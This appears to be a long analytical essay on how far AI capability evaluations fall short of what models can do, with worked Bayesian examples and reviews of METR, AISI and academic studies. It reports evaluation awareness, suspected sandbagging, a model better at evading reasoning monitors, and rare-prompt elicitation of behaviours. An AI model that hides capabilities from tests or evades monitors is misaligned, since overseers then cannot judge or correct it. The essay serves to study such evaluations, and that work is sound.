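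When a suite is too easy, a fitted horizon can therefore be too high or too low, whereas a plain pass rate can only be too low, because it stops at 100%. A model can reach that limit quickly, as AISI found with Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it spent five months building and expected no model released in 2026 to break into. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts.

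The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, which would happen less than one time in twenty if its true success rate were below about 78%. These results don't show how it would fare against a better-defended network. Time and cost still distinguish models when pass rates no longer do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra was slower and more expensive. AISI describes its results as minimum capabilities and thinks the models can probably do more.

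METR has since extended its own suite. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title includes the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report from The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that is right, the 270-hour reading for the older GPT-5.6 Sol was almost certainly too high, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

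The new suite also includes open-ended work that no program can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these leave models much more room to improve before they reach the maximum score, but measurement is slower and the results depend partly on the graders' taste. A low score is also harder to interpret, because the model might lack judgment or might need better instructions about what the graders value.

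### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model might behave differently if it believes the results will affect its release or training, and if it held back on a capability test, its score would be too low. But a model can also notice a test and still do its best, so an evaluator who sees signs of awareness has reason to trust the score less but doesn't know how much to adjust it.

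The usual sign is a remark in the model's written reasoning that the situation looks like a test. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental OpenAI training run. Because awareness can rise this much during training, an evaluator cannot assume that the result of an early check still holds for the finished model.

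The 2026 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, show a less clear trend. Transformer reports that Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned tests far less often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI cautioned in the card that the model might be less aware of being tested, or aware enough not to mention it. METR tested the same model that month and observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment". The newsletter writer thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reported more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

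Counting how often a model mentions being tested is a weak way to measure how often it recognises a test. The share of runs in which it mentions a test is the share in which it recognises one multiplied by how often it then says so. Suppose an older model recognises 40% of tests and mentions half of those, which gives a rate of 20%. If a newer model's rate is 5%, it may recognise only 10% of tests and still mention half of those, or it may recognise 80% and mention one in sixteen. The newer model is easier to test than the older one in the first case and much harder in the second, but an evaluator who only counts remarks cannot distinguish the two cases.

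A better approach is to make the test resemble ordinary use and see whether behaviour changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes "deployment simulation", in which researchers take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and have the new model write a new final reply. To check the method, they simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the results with its actual behaviour. For the median category of forbidden content, the simulated rate was off by a factor of 1.2. The method provides good evidence of how a model will usually behave, but much weaker evidence of latent capability, because users rarely ask for the most dangerous thing a model can do, and a test that includes such requests will tend to look like a test.

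The evidence that these models deliberately sandbag is weak. Some of GPT-6.2 Astra's biology results barely improved or got worse, which led thezvi to suspect sandbagging, but the test results conflicted and this is his own interpretation. Monitoring written reasoning is becoming a less reliable check. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading reasoning monitors in some tests, although METR had judged earlier in the year that such monitoring was still likely to work.

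### What outside testers can reach

Outside evaluators can only elicit capabilities with the access developers give them. They may lack a version of the model without refusals, or the means to fine-tune it, and nearly all such limits lower the score. The evaluation report usually lists what the developer supplied, so a reader can often see the problem without running any tests.

Disagreement between testers is another clue. According to thezvi's account of the card, OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities at its High threshold showed a slight decline, while the outside firm Sequitur Research found large improvements. The tests differ, so both results may be right. But if evaluators measure the same skill and one gets a much higher score, that score is the better guide to L, provided the model did not cheat.

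Evaluators also have little time. METR first uses a small set of development tasks to learn how a new model behaves and choose a harness, then launches about 1,000 runs on a separate set of tasks. In theory the runs take a day, but equipment fails, tasks need repair, and people have to review suspicious results. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR also says it cannot cover every release. Its tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a measured horizon, and METR warns readers not to treat the tracker as a complete record of the most capable models. Someone who takes the highest point on the chart as the current frontier may be starting from a value of D that is already too low.

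METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement for the GPT-5.6 Sol report, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. It advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Such an agreement does not change the score, but it affects which results reach readers, and they cannot estimate how much.

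Giving testers better access does not always help readers either. In the autumn of 2026, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings relied on the redacted material. Researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence even though they could see all of it, and outside readers share that uncertainty without being able to check the evidence themselves.

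Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. But this access depends on company policy, so an evaluator planning a long series of comparable measurements cannot count on having the same access next year.

### Old models in new papers

Academic research has a simpler version of the same problem, because many papers test models that were already behind the frontier. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a scholarly database for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 18,574 that evaluate language models. For 12,668 of these, they could compare the tested models with the best publicly available one. They compared them using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into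 one number and scores GPT-5 at 150.

The median paper's models were 10.45 points below the frontier when evaluated, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 is 7.9 points. Part of the lag comes from testing an older generation and part from choosing a cheaper model, such as GPT-4o-mini when GPT-4o was available.

Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the evaluation dates, because only 18.4% of the papers they examined in full text gave one. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Errors in the estimated dates could explain part of the difference from the headline figure, and so could a tendency for careful authors to use newer models. Either way, the typical gap is positive, but its size is uncertain by a factor of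 about three.

Papers often omit the settings too. Among papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% reported in the full text whether reasoning was switched on, and 2.2% did so in the abstract. Small losses from several settings can add up. In an illustration by Gringras and Salahshoor, nine choices that each preserve 90% of a model's performance together preserve only 39%, if the losses are independent. They acknowledge that real settings interact, and one may offset the loss from another.

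Readers tend not to notice any of this, because about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. A statement that AI cannot diagnose a disease may be accurate for one small model with its reasoning off, but it understates what current frontier models can do by an unknown amount. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the experiments, so they cannot say how many conclusions a current model would overturn. A forecaster can still use such a paper as a measurement of D for the model it names, on the settings it reports. A paper that reports no settings is a very poor baseline for adding an overhang.

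### Is the elicitation gap growing?

Despite this, some researchers argue that the gap between what models can do and what evaluators can elicit has narrowed, or at least stopped growing, since GPT-4. GPT-3 failed at some arithmetic it could do when asked to think step by step, and users had to discover that prompt. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length and use tools, on enormous numbers of tasks with checkable answers. These researchers argue that developers are in effect doing the elicitation before anyone else sees the model, with far more money than any evaluator has.

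If that is right, outside improvements should bring small returns, and some results are consistent with this. METR found no obvious alternative harness that did better than its own with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and OpenAI's extra cybersecurity training improved gpt-oss only a little. People who hold this view also doubt that a better harness is worth as much as waiting six months for a better-trained model. They accept that very heavy spending on computation at the time of use might gain the equivalent of six to twelve months of progress, but consider it too expensive for most purposes.

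The argument is weaker for work that nobody can grade automatically, because developers have trained models on it less. As a conservative bound, its supporters propose assuming that with good elicitation a model could do messy work as well as it does the checkable work it was trained on. They would treat a model with a 12-hour horizon on software tasks as able to do 12 hours of planning or negotiation. METR's November results, in which models did worse on judgment than on code, suggest that this assumption would usually overstate current performance, as a safety bound should. The bound fails for any skill at which a model is unexpectedly better than at software, and evaluators would most like to know about those skills in advance.

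Those who expect the gap to widen point out that developers move on to the next model before anyone has studied the last one properly, and that techniques discovered later often work on existing models. The success of reasoning models, for example, showed that earlier training methods had left a good deal of ability unused. It would be surprising if today's methods were the final ones, and failing to think of a better technique now is weak evidence that nobody will find one in the next three years.

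They also expect current elicitation methods to fail once models surpass the people who write the demonstrations and grade the answers. This failure need not be sudden. Evaluators watch for models that deliberately deceive them and tend to treat other shortfalls in performance as harmless. A gradual weakening of elicitation would be neither deliberate nor harmless, so it might go unnoticed for several generations of models.

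The two sides are partly talking about different quantities, so both could be right. The first mostly means the elicitation gap, and mostly in coding. The second includes methods that do not exist yet, so it is talking about L at a much later date t. There is some evidence against even the narrower claim, because GPT-5.6 Sol was a heavily trained reasoning model and changing two settings nearly tripled its score on ARC-AGI-3. Whether the gap is constant also depends on the unit. If better elicitation always multiplies a model's horizon by 1.5, the gap is constant as a ratio, but it adds one hour to a two-hour horizon and 20 hours to a 40-hour one.

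One proposed check is to run the best models from 6, 12 and 18 months ago with today's best harness. If an old model comes close to current ones, much of the apparent progress in models was ability that evaluators had missed. For example, if an old model scored 30% with the harness of its day and scores 45% with today's, while the current model scores 70% with today's, then 15 points of the 40-point improvement were already available in the old model. Repeating this for several generations would show whether the missed part is growing.

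For a fair comparison, the evaluator should tune the harness for each model. Today's harnesses suit models trained to use them, so an older model may gain little from compaction or a complicated set of tools. The biggest gains since GPT-4 probably came from reinforcement learning, which a harness cannot supply. A full version of the check would therefore retrain the old models with current methods, which only the developers can do for closed models.

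A model's age also distorts the result. An 18-month-old model benefits from 18 months of new techniques and a 6-month-old model from only six, so the older one will seem to have had the larger gap even if both were elicited equally well at release. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing models at the same age, for instance by testing each one at release and again a year later with the methods available at the time. The newest models can't be compared this way until a year after their release.

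## Why a weaker test puts more weight on the forecast

Before testing a model, evaluators can forecast its capability from how well earlier models did, how fast capabilities have been growing and perhaps how much computation went into training it. If they doubt that the test drew out the model's best performance, they can combine the result with this forecast using a small Bayesian model, which takes the forecast as its prior estimate and revises it according to how informative the test is. The less sure they are of how much the test missed, the closer their estimate should stay to the forecast.

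### The weighting formula

Let θ be the model's true capability, meaning the best that the stated actor could get from it with methods known at the time of the test. The forecast of θ is f, with standard deviation σ_f (if errors follow a normal distribution, about two thirds of them are smaller than one standard deviation). The test reads

y = θ − g + ε

where g is the elicitation gap and ε is random noise, such as luck in which tasks the suite contains, with standard deviation σ_ε. Nobody knows g exactly, but suppose the evaluators expect a gap of ḡ, with standard deviation σ_g. They first correct the reading by adding ḡ, and then average it with the forecast:

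estimate = w(y + ḡ) + (1 − w)f

w = σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_g² + σ_ε²)

The standard deviation of the estimate is σ_f√(1 − w). If σ_g is very large, w is close to zero and the evaluators' estimate stays close to their original forecast. Repeating the same test reduces σ_ε but not σ_g, so the test remains weak.

The weight on the forecast depends on uncertainty about the gap between measured and actual capability. The size of the gap only changes how much to correct the test result. A test that always reads exactly one doubling too low is as useful as a perfect one, because anyone can add the doubling back.

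### One reading, two tests

In an invented example, capability is a 50% time horizon, measured in doublings above one hour, so 3 means 8 hours and 4 means 16. The forecast is 4, with σ_f = 1. This is not especially vague, given how much estimates of the growth rate can change. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons on its cyber tasks were doubling every eight months, and it later revised that to about four months. Over a year, the first rate gives 1.5 doublings and the second about 3.

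The test result is 3, with σ_ε = 0.5, and a safety threshold is set at 32 hours, or 5 doublings. The evaluators might have used strong elicitation or weak elicitation (for example, a rushed harness or a model that cheated on the longest tasks).

| | Strong elicitation | Weak elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Test reading | 3 (8 h) | 3 (8 h) |
| Expected gap, ḡ | 0.25 | 1 |
| Uncertainty about the gap, σ_g | 0.25 | 1.5 |
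| Corrected reading | 3.25 (9.5 h) | 4 (16 h) |
| Weight on the corrected test, w | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Estimate | 3.43 (about 11 h) | 4 (16 h) |
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Chance that θ exceeds 32 h | under 0.1% | about 12% |

Before the test, the forecast alone gave a 16% chance of exceeding 32 hours. The strong test nearly eliminates that chance, while the weak one reduces it by only four percentage points. Someone who sees only the headline score of 8 hours can't tell whether the test was strong or weak.

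Most of the 12% comes from uncertainty about the gap. If the evaluators still expected the gap to be a full doubling but knew it almost as well as in the strong case (σ_g = 0.25), the estimate would still be 16 hours, and the chance of exceeding 32 hours would be 2%. Whether 12% is acceptable depends on the consequences if the model exceeded the threshold.

The normal distribution is only an approximation here. The gap g cannot be negative, because a model's best performance is at least as good as what it has genuinely shown, but in the weak case the normal distribution gives a negative gap a 25% chance before the test. Ruling out negative gaps changes the results only slightly, raising the estimate to about 18 hours and the chance of exceeding the threshold to 14%. The correction matters much more when a weak test gives a high reading. If the weak test had read 5, the formula would still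 give it a weight of 0.29 and put the chance of exceeding 32 hours at 31%, even though the model had just shown a horizon of 32 hours. Ruling out negative gaps raises that chance to about 68%. Evaluators should therefore discount a weak test only when its result is low.

The strong test's figure is also sensitive to errors in judging how strong the elicitation was. Suppose there is a one-in-twenty chance that the elicitation was as weak as in the right-hand column and the evaluators failed to notice. The chance of exceeding the threshold is then about 0.5%, roughly eight times what the formula gives for the strong test.

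### What a failed test can establish

Many safety tests ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether a model can break into a particular network. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a failure to find the capability should change an evaluator's mind. Let q₁ be the chance that the test procedure brings out the capability when the model has it, and q₀ the chance that the procedure reports the capability when the model lacks it. After n independent failures, the odds that the model has the capability are multiplied by

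Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Suppose there are no false alarms (q₀ = 0) and the chance of a dangerous capability before the test is 16%, as in the horizon example. If a procedure that finds the capability 90% of the time when it is present is run once and doesn't find it, that chance falls to about 2%. If the procedure finds it only 30% of the time, the chance falls to about 12%.

To estimate q₁, an evaluator needs a positive control, which is a reference model known to have the capability. The password-locked models described earlier can serve as one. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such references but rarely report how often their procedure succeeds on them, and without that rate nobody can tell how much weight to give a failed test. The estimate will be too high if the model under test recognises the evaluation and behaves differently from the reference model.

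Repeated attempts help less than the exponent n implies. If an expert sends a model a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, that counts as one attempt. Five independent attempts with q₁ = 0.3 would reduce the 16% to about 3%, but if all five lack the same necessary tool, the last four add no information.

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, are more pessimistic about what a failed test shows. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), they argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but never an upper one, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation was complete. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow flaws (a common kind of memory error) in a security benchmark. With a new harness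 called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

A companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), sets out what someone must assume to infer that a model is safe because it failed a test. The evaluators must have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm. Their test tasks must be necessary steps towards that harm, so that a model that fails them could not cause it by another route. And they must have elicited the capability adequately. The weighting formula covers only the last assumption, so a perfectly elicited score on the wrong task has a small σ_g even though it may be weak evidence about the danger.

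For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify assuming that their elicitation is adequate if they can fine-tune the model and use versions without safety training while the public cannot. Evaluators lose that advantage if someone steals the model. For a model acting on its own, Barnett and Thiergart do not see how anyone could currently justify the assumption.

A Bayesian can accept all of this and still learn from a failed test, because evidence can make a capability less likely without ruling it out. The disagreement is about whether anyone can defend a particular value of σ_g. The strong column above depends on σ_g = 0.25, and an evaluator who can't give a reason for that number can't justify the 0.1%. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks, recommends that developers publish each result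 as a lower bound together with the elicitation conditions. This would at least let outsiders choose their own σ_g.

Barnett and Thiergart are no more confident in forecasts than in tests. Developers usually look for precursors, milder abilities that they expect to appear before a dangerous one, and treat their absence as a sign that the next model will be safe. This works only if the precursor comes first, and early enough for the next round of tests to catch it. But a single underlying improvement might produce both abilities at once. Forecasters could earn trust through a good track record, but there may be too few generations of models before the dangerous ones to build one. If these doubts raise σ_f from 1 to 2 in the weak example, the weight on the test rises to 0.62 and the chance of exceeding 32 hours rises to 21%. The test gets more weight only because the forecast is less certain,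 and the evaluators know less overall.

### Delays in detecting a crossed threshold

An inadequate test can also give its warning late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model a suite of tests that covers levels of danger from 0 to 10. The result of the evaluation is the highest level at which any test detects the capability. Each level u has a sensitivity r(u), the rate at which tests there detect a capability that the model has. If the model has reached level y and the threshold is at y*, the chance that the suite has missed the crossing is

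P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

Bova and colleagues set the danger threshold at 5 and let the true danger rise by one level per time step. They compare two test suites, and sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the results they report. The more sensitive suite detects the crossing after half a step on average, and the less sensitive one after 1.5 steps. The chance that the less sensitive suite still hasn't detected the crossing when the model reaches level 10 is just under 10%.

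They then suppose that testers lack the resources to build hard tests, so sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. For the less sensitive suite, the integral is now 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, and the chance of a miss is about 40%. The sensitive suite still misses only about 10% of the time, because one level just above the threshold is well covered. If the threshold moves into the thinly tested range, both suites miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

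The average delay can be misleading because it includes only the crossings that the suite detected. When the hard tests disappear, the less sensitive suite's average delay falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 because the suite now misses many crossings that it would have detected late.

The model also suggests that an exponential distribution suits g better than a normal one. If the sensitivity k is constant and we ignore the bottom of the scale, the gap between the true level and the detected one is exponentially distributed, so it is never negative, and its mean and standard deviation are both 1/k. Halving the sensitivity therefore doubles both the expected gap and the uncertainty about it. In the horizon example, the weak test likewise has a larger ḡ and a larger σ_g.

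Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the model is hard to apply. It puts all danger on a single scale and assumes no false alarms, and nobody has worked out how sensitive real evaluations are. The numbers are illustrative, but detection should depend on where the tests lie on the scale in other settings too. A suite with many easy tests and few hard ones can track progress accurately for years and then miss the threshold it was built to detect.

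Forecasts matter even before the test is run, because testers use them to decide which tests to build. If the forecast were accurate, testers would do best to concentrate on the level the next model will reach and the levels just below it. But if past estimates were too low, forecasts based on them will also be too low, and testers will build tests that are too easy for the next model. Bova and colleagues warn that such biases accumulate over time.

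### Forecasts that inherit the gap

The most serious objection to relying on the forecast when a test is weak is that the forecast may be based on the same kind of test, run on older models. Most capability forecasts fit a trend to the test scores of earlier models. Such a trend predicts the next score, so if every earlier score was too low, the prediction will be too low as well.

To see the effect, split the error in the elicitation gap into a part c that past and present tests share and a part that is new. Once the evaluators have corrected both sources for the expected gap, they have

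forecast = θ − c + u

corrected test = θ − c + v

where u and v are independent errors. Subtracting one from the other gives u − v, and c has vanished. The forecast and the test can agree perfectly while both are far too low, and comparing them will never reveal it.

The comparison can still reveal a change in the gap. Redwood Research notes that if a model began to sandbag, its scores might fall below the earlier trend, since it would be hard for the model to underperform by the right amount to keep the curve smooth. But an irregular trend would hide such a fall, and a gap present from the start would not cause one.

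In the weak example, σ_g was 1.5. Suppose the shared part has a standard deviation of 1.2 and the new part 0.9 (their squares add to 1.5²). The forecaster's σ_f of 1 came from checking old forecasts against old scores, so it measures u but not c. The forecast and the corrected test both still give 16 hours.

| Sources and assumptions | Chance that θ exceeds 32 h |
|---|---|
| Forecast and test, errors assumed independent | 12% |
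| Forecast and test, with the shared error included | 24% |
| The same, plus another forecast fitted to the same scores | 23% |
| The same, plus a source free of the shared error | 11% |

In the last two rows, the added source also gives 16 hours, and its own error has a standard deviation of 1. Including the shared error doubles the risk, from 12% to 24%. The second forecast from the same scores barely reduces the risk, while a source of similar precision without the shared error more than halves it.

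These figures assume that the forecaster has already added the average past gap to the trend. If 4 is instead a forecast of the next score, and past scores were typically one doubling too low, then the forecast of θ should be 5. The combined estimate then rises to about 23 hours, and the chance of exceeding 32 hours rises to 36%.

Because the shared error c affects the test and the forecast equally, their weights depend only on their independent errors, and the weight on the test rises from 0.29 to 0.49. Evaluators should give the forecast more weight when a test is weaker only if that weakness is new. If the tests behind the trend were just as weak, evaluators should be less confident in both the test and the forecast.

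Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the limits on their combined precision tend to be "remarkably low". If the errors of n equally precise forecasts have pairwise correlation ρ, the forecasts are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, five forecasts are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of forecasts is equivalent to more than two.

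Even so, in practice, forecasters often ignore correlations when they choose weights. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, reports that people usually estimate correlations so badly that combinations which ignore them do better. Ignoring correlations is fairly safe when choosing weights. In the example with shared error, using a weight of 0.29 instead of 0.49 raises the standard deviation of the combined estimate only from 1.40 to 1.43. But a forecaster who also ignores the correlation when stating the uncertainty reports a standard deviation of 0.85, and a risk half as large as it should be.

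AISI's own tests suggest that a shared error of this kind exists and is growing. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that the best models' time horizon was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The horizon doubled every 67 to 91 days at the smaller budget and every 40 to 50 days at the larger one, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. A forecaster using only the low-budget scores would start 2.8 doublings too low. At the midpoint of each range, the shortfall would grow by another 1.7 doublings in six months. A constant correction would not fix this, because the low-budget trend is too shallow. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, similarly warns that low-budget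 evaluations may miss improvements in how well models turn extra computation into performance.

### Evidence with different errors

A forecaster can reduce the shared error only with evidence that does not depend on the same methods of elicitation. The amount of computation used in training is one candidate, since a developer can record it without prompting the model, and a poor harness can't make it look smaller. Converting computation into capability is harder, because the usual method is a curve fitted to past test scores, which reintroduces c. Computation is therefore most useful for showing that a new model ought to be well ahead of the last one. If the new model's training run was ten times larger and its score has barely moved, there is reason to suspect the test. Computation is also only one of the inputs that Barnett and Thiergart would want tracked, since better data, training methods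 and algorithms can raise capability without more computation.

Evidence from real-world use depends less on any test. Millions of users try prompts, tools and budgets that no evaluator would think of, and some find abilities that the tests missed, as Mollick did with Astra and Blender. A confirmed success raises the lower bound on θ regardless of the test result. The absence of confirmed successes is much weaker evidence, because most users never attempt anything dangerous and the few who do are unlikely to report it. An unreleased model also has little real-world use to observe.

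Adding a different kind of test can help if its weakness is also different. A low-budget automated evaluation may miss what a model could do with more time, and a study in which experts work alongside the model for a week may miss what it could do after fine-tuning. There is less reason to expect both results to be wrong in the same direction by the same amount. Two automated suites with the same harness and token limit would give much less protection against shared error, even if their tasks were completely different. This approach would fail if a model knowingly held back on everything it recognised as a test. Kaur argues that if every result depends on a single decision by the model to underperform, that decision limits what all the tests together can show.

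## Estimating the gap from past elicitation gains

The weighting formula uses the expected gap, ḡ, and the uncertainty about it, σ_g. A single test cannot supply either, but evaluators can try to estimate both from how much earlier models gained after their first tests. A new model may gain about as much, with a similar spread. AISI suggested in 2025 that elicitation experiments could be used this way, to indicate with few resources where capabilities are heading. Past gains are hard to compare, however, because they are measured in many units and start from very different baselines.

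### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten points on a maths test and ten points on a general-knowledge test may represent very different amounts of progress. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) proposes a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain* (CEG), which is the factor by which training computation would have to grow to match the benefit of an elicitation method. If a model trained with computation C scores higher with the method, and reaching that score without the method would take an estimated training computation of C′, the gain is C′/C.

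One of their examples uses a verifier, a second model trained to judge whether a solution to a maths problem is correct. A version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one the verifier rated highest. It beat a version with 175 billion parameters that had no verifier. Training the larger version took about 26 times as much computation, so the gain from the verifier was at least 26-fold.

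A gain can also be expressed as time. If developers increase training computation fivefold a year, then

months of scaling = 12 × ln(CEG) / ln(5)

A gain of 5 equals 12 months of scaling, and a gain of 20 equals about 22 months. The last column of this table gives the formula's result for some of the methods in the survey.

| Method | CEG | One-time cost (share of training) | Cost per use | Months of scaling |
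|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 | 0.1% | unchanged | over 22 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | over 9 | none | 10 times | over 16 |
| Verifier and 100 solutions | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times | over 24 |
| Agent that searches through possible actions | over 10 | none | 80 times | over 17 |
| Better training and selection of programs (AlphaCode) | about 6 | 0.45% | under 2 times | about 13 |

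Most of the methods in the survey had gains equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Converting these gains into months of progress is less certain, because algorithms also improve. If training computation grew fivefold a year and better algorithms made each unit of it three times as effective every year, effective computation would grow fifteenfold a year, and a twentyfold gain would be worth about 13 months.

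Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They relied on papers by the researchers who introduced the methods, who had reason to choose benchmarks where the methods worked well. A high gain can also mean that extra training barely helps on that benchmark. For one combination of cleaner training data and majority voting, a fitted curve gave a gain of 1.2 million on a set of hard maths problems, which would be nearly nine years of scaling. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high.

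A forecaster also cannot multiply the gains from separate methods together. When the AlphaCode researchers added six improvements one at a time to a small programming model, its solve rate rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six steps lowered it slightly. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish as more methods are combined, though they found too few studies of combinations to say how fast.

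### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In 2024 METR measured such gains directly. It assembled 195 moderately easy tasks for agents, such as repairing a server, building a small web service and answering hard science questions with a browser. In a simple harness, the success rate rose from 5% for GPT-4 with only pretraining to 30% for the versions that OpenAI had trained further. This gain was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's best harness.

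METR then kept the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and improved the harness. It added tools for browsing, vision and editing files, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. Together these raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, an increase that was not statistically significant. Changing the harness can also lower performance, since two ready-made open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent with the same model.

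METR listed biases in both directions. It left out some groups of tasks on which a GPT-4 Turbo agent never succeeded, which probably exaggerated the differences between agents. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model, so part of the jump from 5% to 30% may reflect weak initial prompts. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public interface, and its tasks were not especially dangerous. OpenAI might have optimised less for dangerous tasks, leaving more room for improvement on them.

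A forecaster who has tested a raw pretrained model should expect a jump like the one from 5% to 30%. One who has tested a finished product, which its developer has already trained to follow instructions and use tools, has more reason to expect a gain like the smaller one.

### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to get more from a fixed model is to try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

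1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@k is the probability that a model succeeds at least once in k attempts. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, pass@k is about 10% for ten attempts, 63% for 100 and more than 99% for 500. A test with few attempts can therefore easily miss a capability. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row, but an attacker who made 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

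The formula usually overestimates success over repeated attempts if p is averaged across tasks. For example, a model that succeeds 10% of the time on one task in ten and never on the rest has an average success rate of 1%. With a hundred attempts per task, it would solve about 10% of the tasks, but the formula would predict 63%. Evaluators should therefore estimate p for each task, apply the formula and average the results. Even this estimate may be too high, because attempts at the same task may share a misunderstanding that repetition won't correct, and failed attempts on a live system may alert its defenders.

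The formula also counts a correct answer as a success even if nobody recognizes it. An attacker can see whether an exploit opened the system, and a programmer can see whether code passes its tests. A novice with 100 different laboratory protocols has no such check, and trying each one could take weeks. If 1% of a model's answers are right, and an attacker accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones, only 17% of the accepted answers will be right.

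*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measured how much recognizing a correct answer matters by letting models submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, resubmission added 25 points when the harness told the model whether each answer was right and 9 points when it did not. Even the 9 points overstate what an unaided user would get, because the researchers credited a run if any of its answers was right. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. In a small pilot, though, a language model that chose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, so an attacker may be able to automate part of the checking.

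### Forecasting rare successes

Attackers can also vary the prompt, and one unusual wording may work far more often than the rest. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict how well the best of many prompts will work from a much smaller sample. They call the chance that a given prompt produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. If n people send different prompts, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that at least one succeeds is

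1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Much of the risk often comes from the few largest probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −log p for the best prompt by roughly the same factor, where p is the probability that the prompt works. For example, if the best of 100 prompts works once in a million tries and the best of 1,000 works once in 10,000, −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. If the pattern continues, the best of 10,000 prompts will work about once in 460 tries and the best of 100,000 about once in 60. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the sample.

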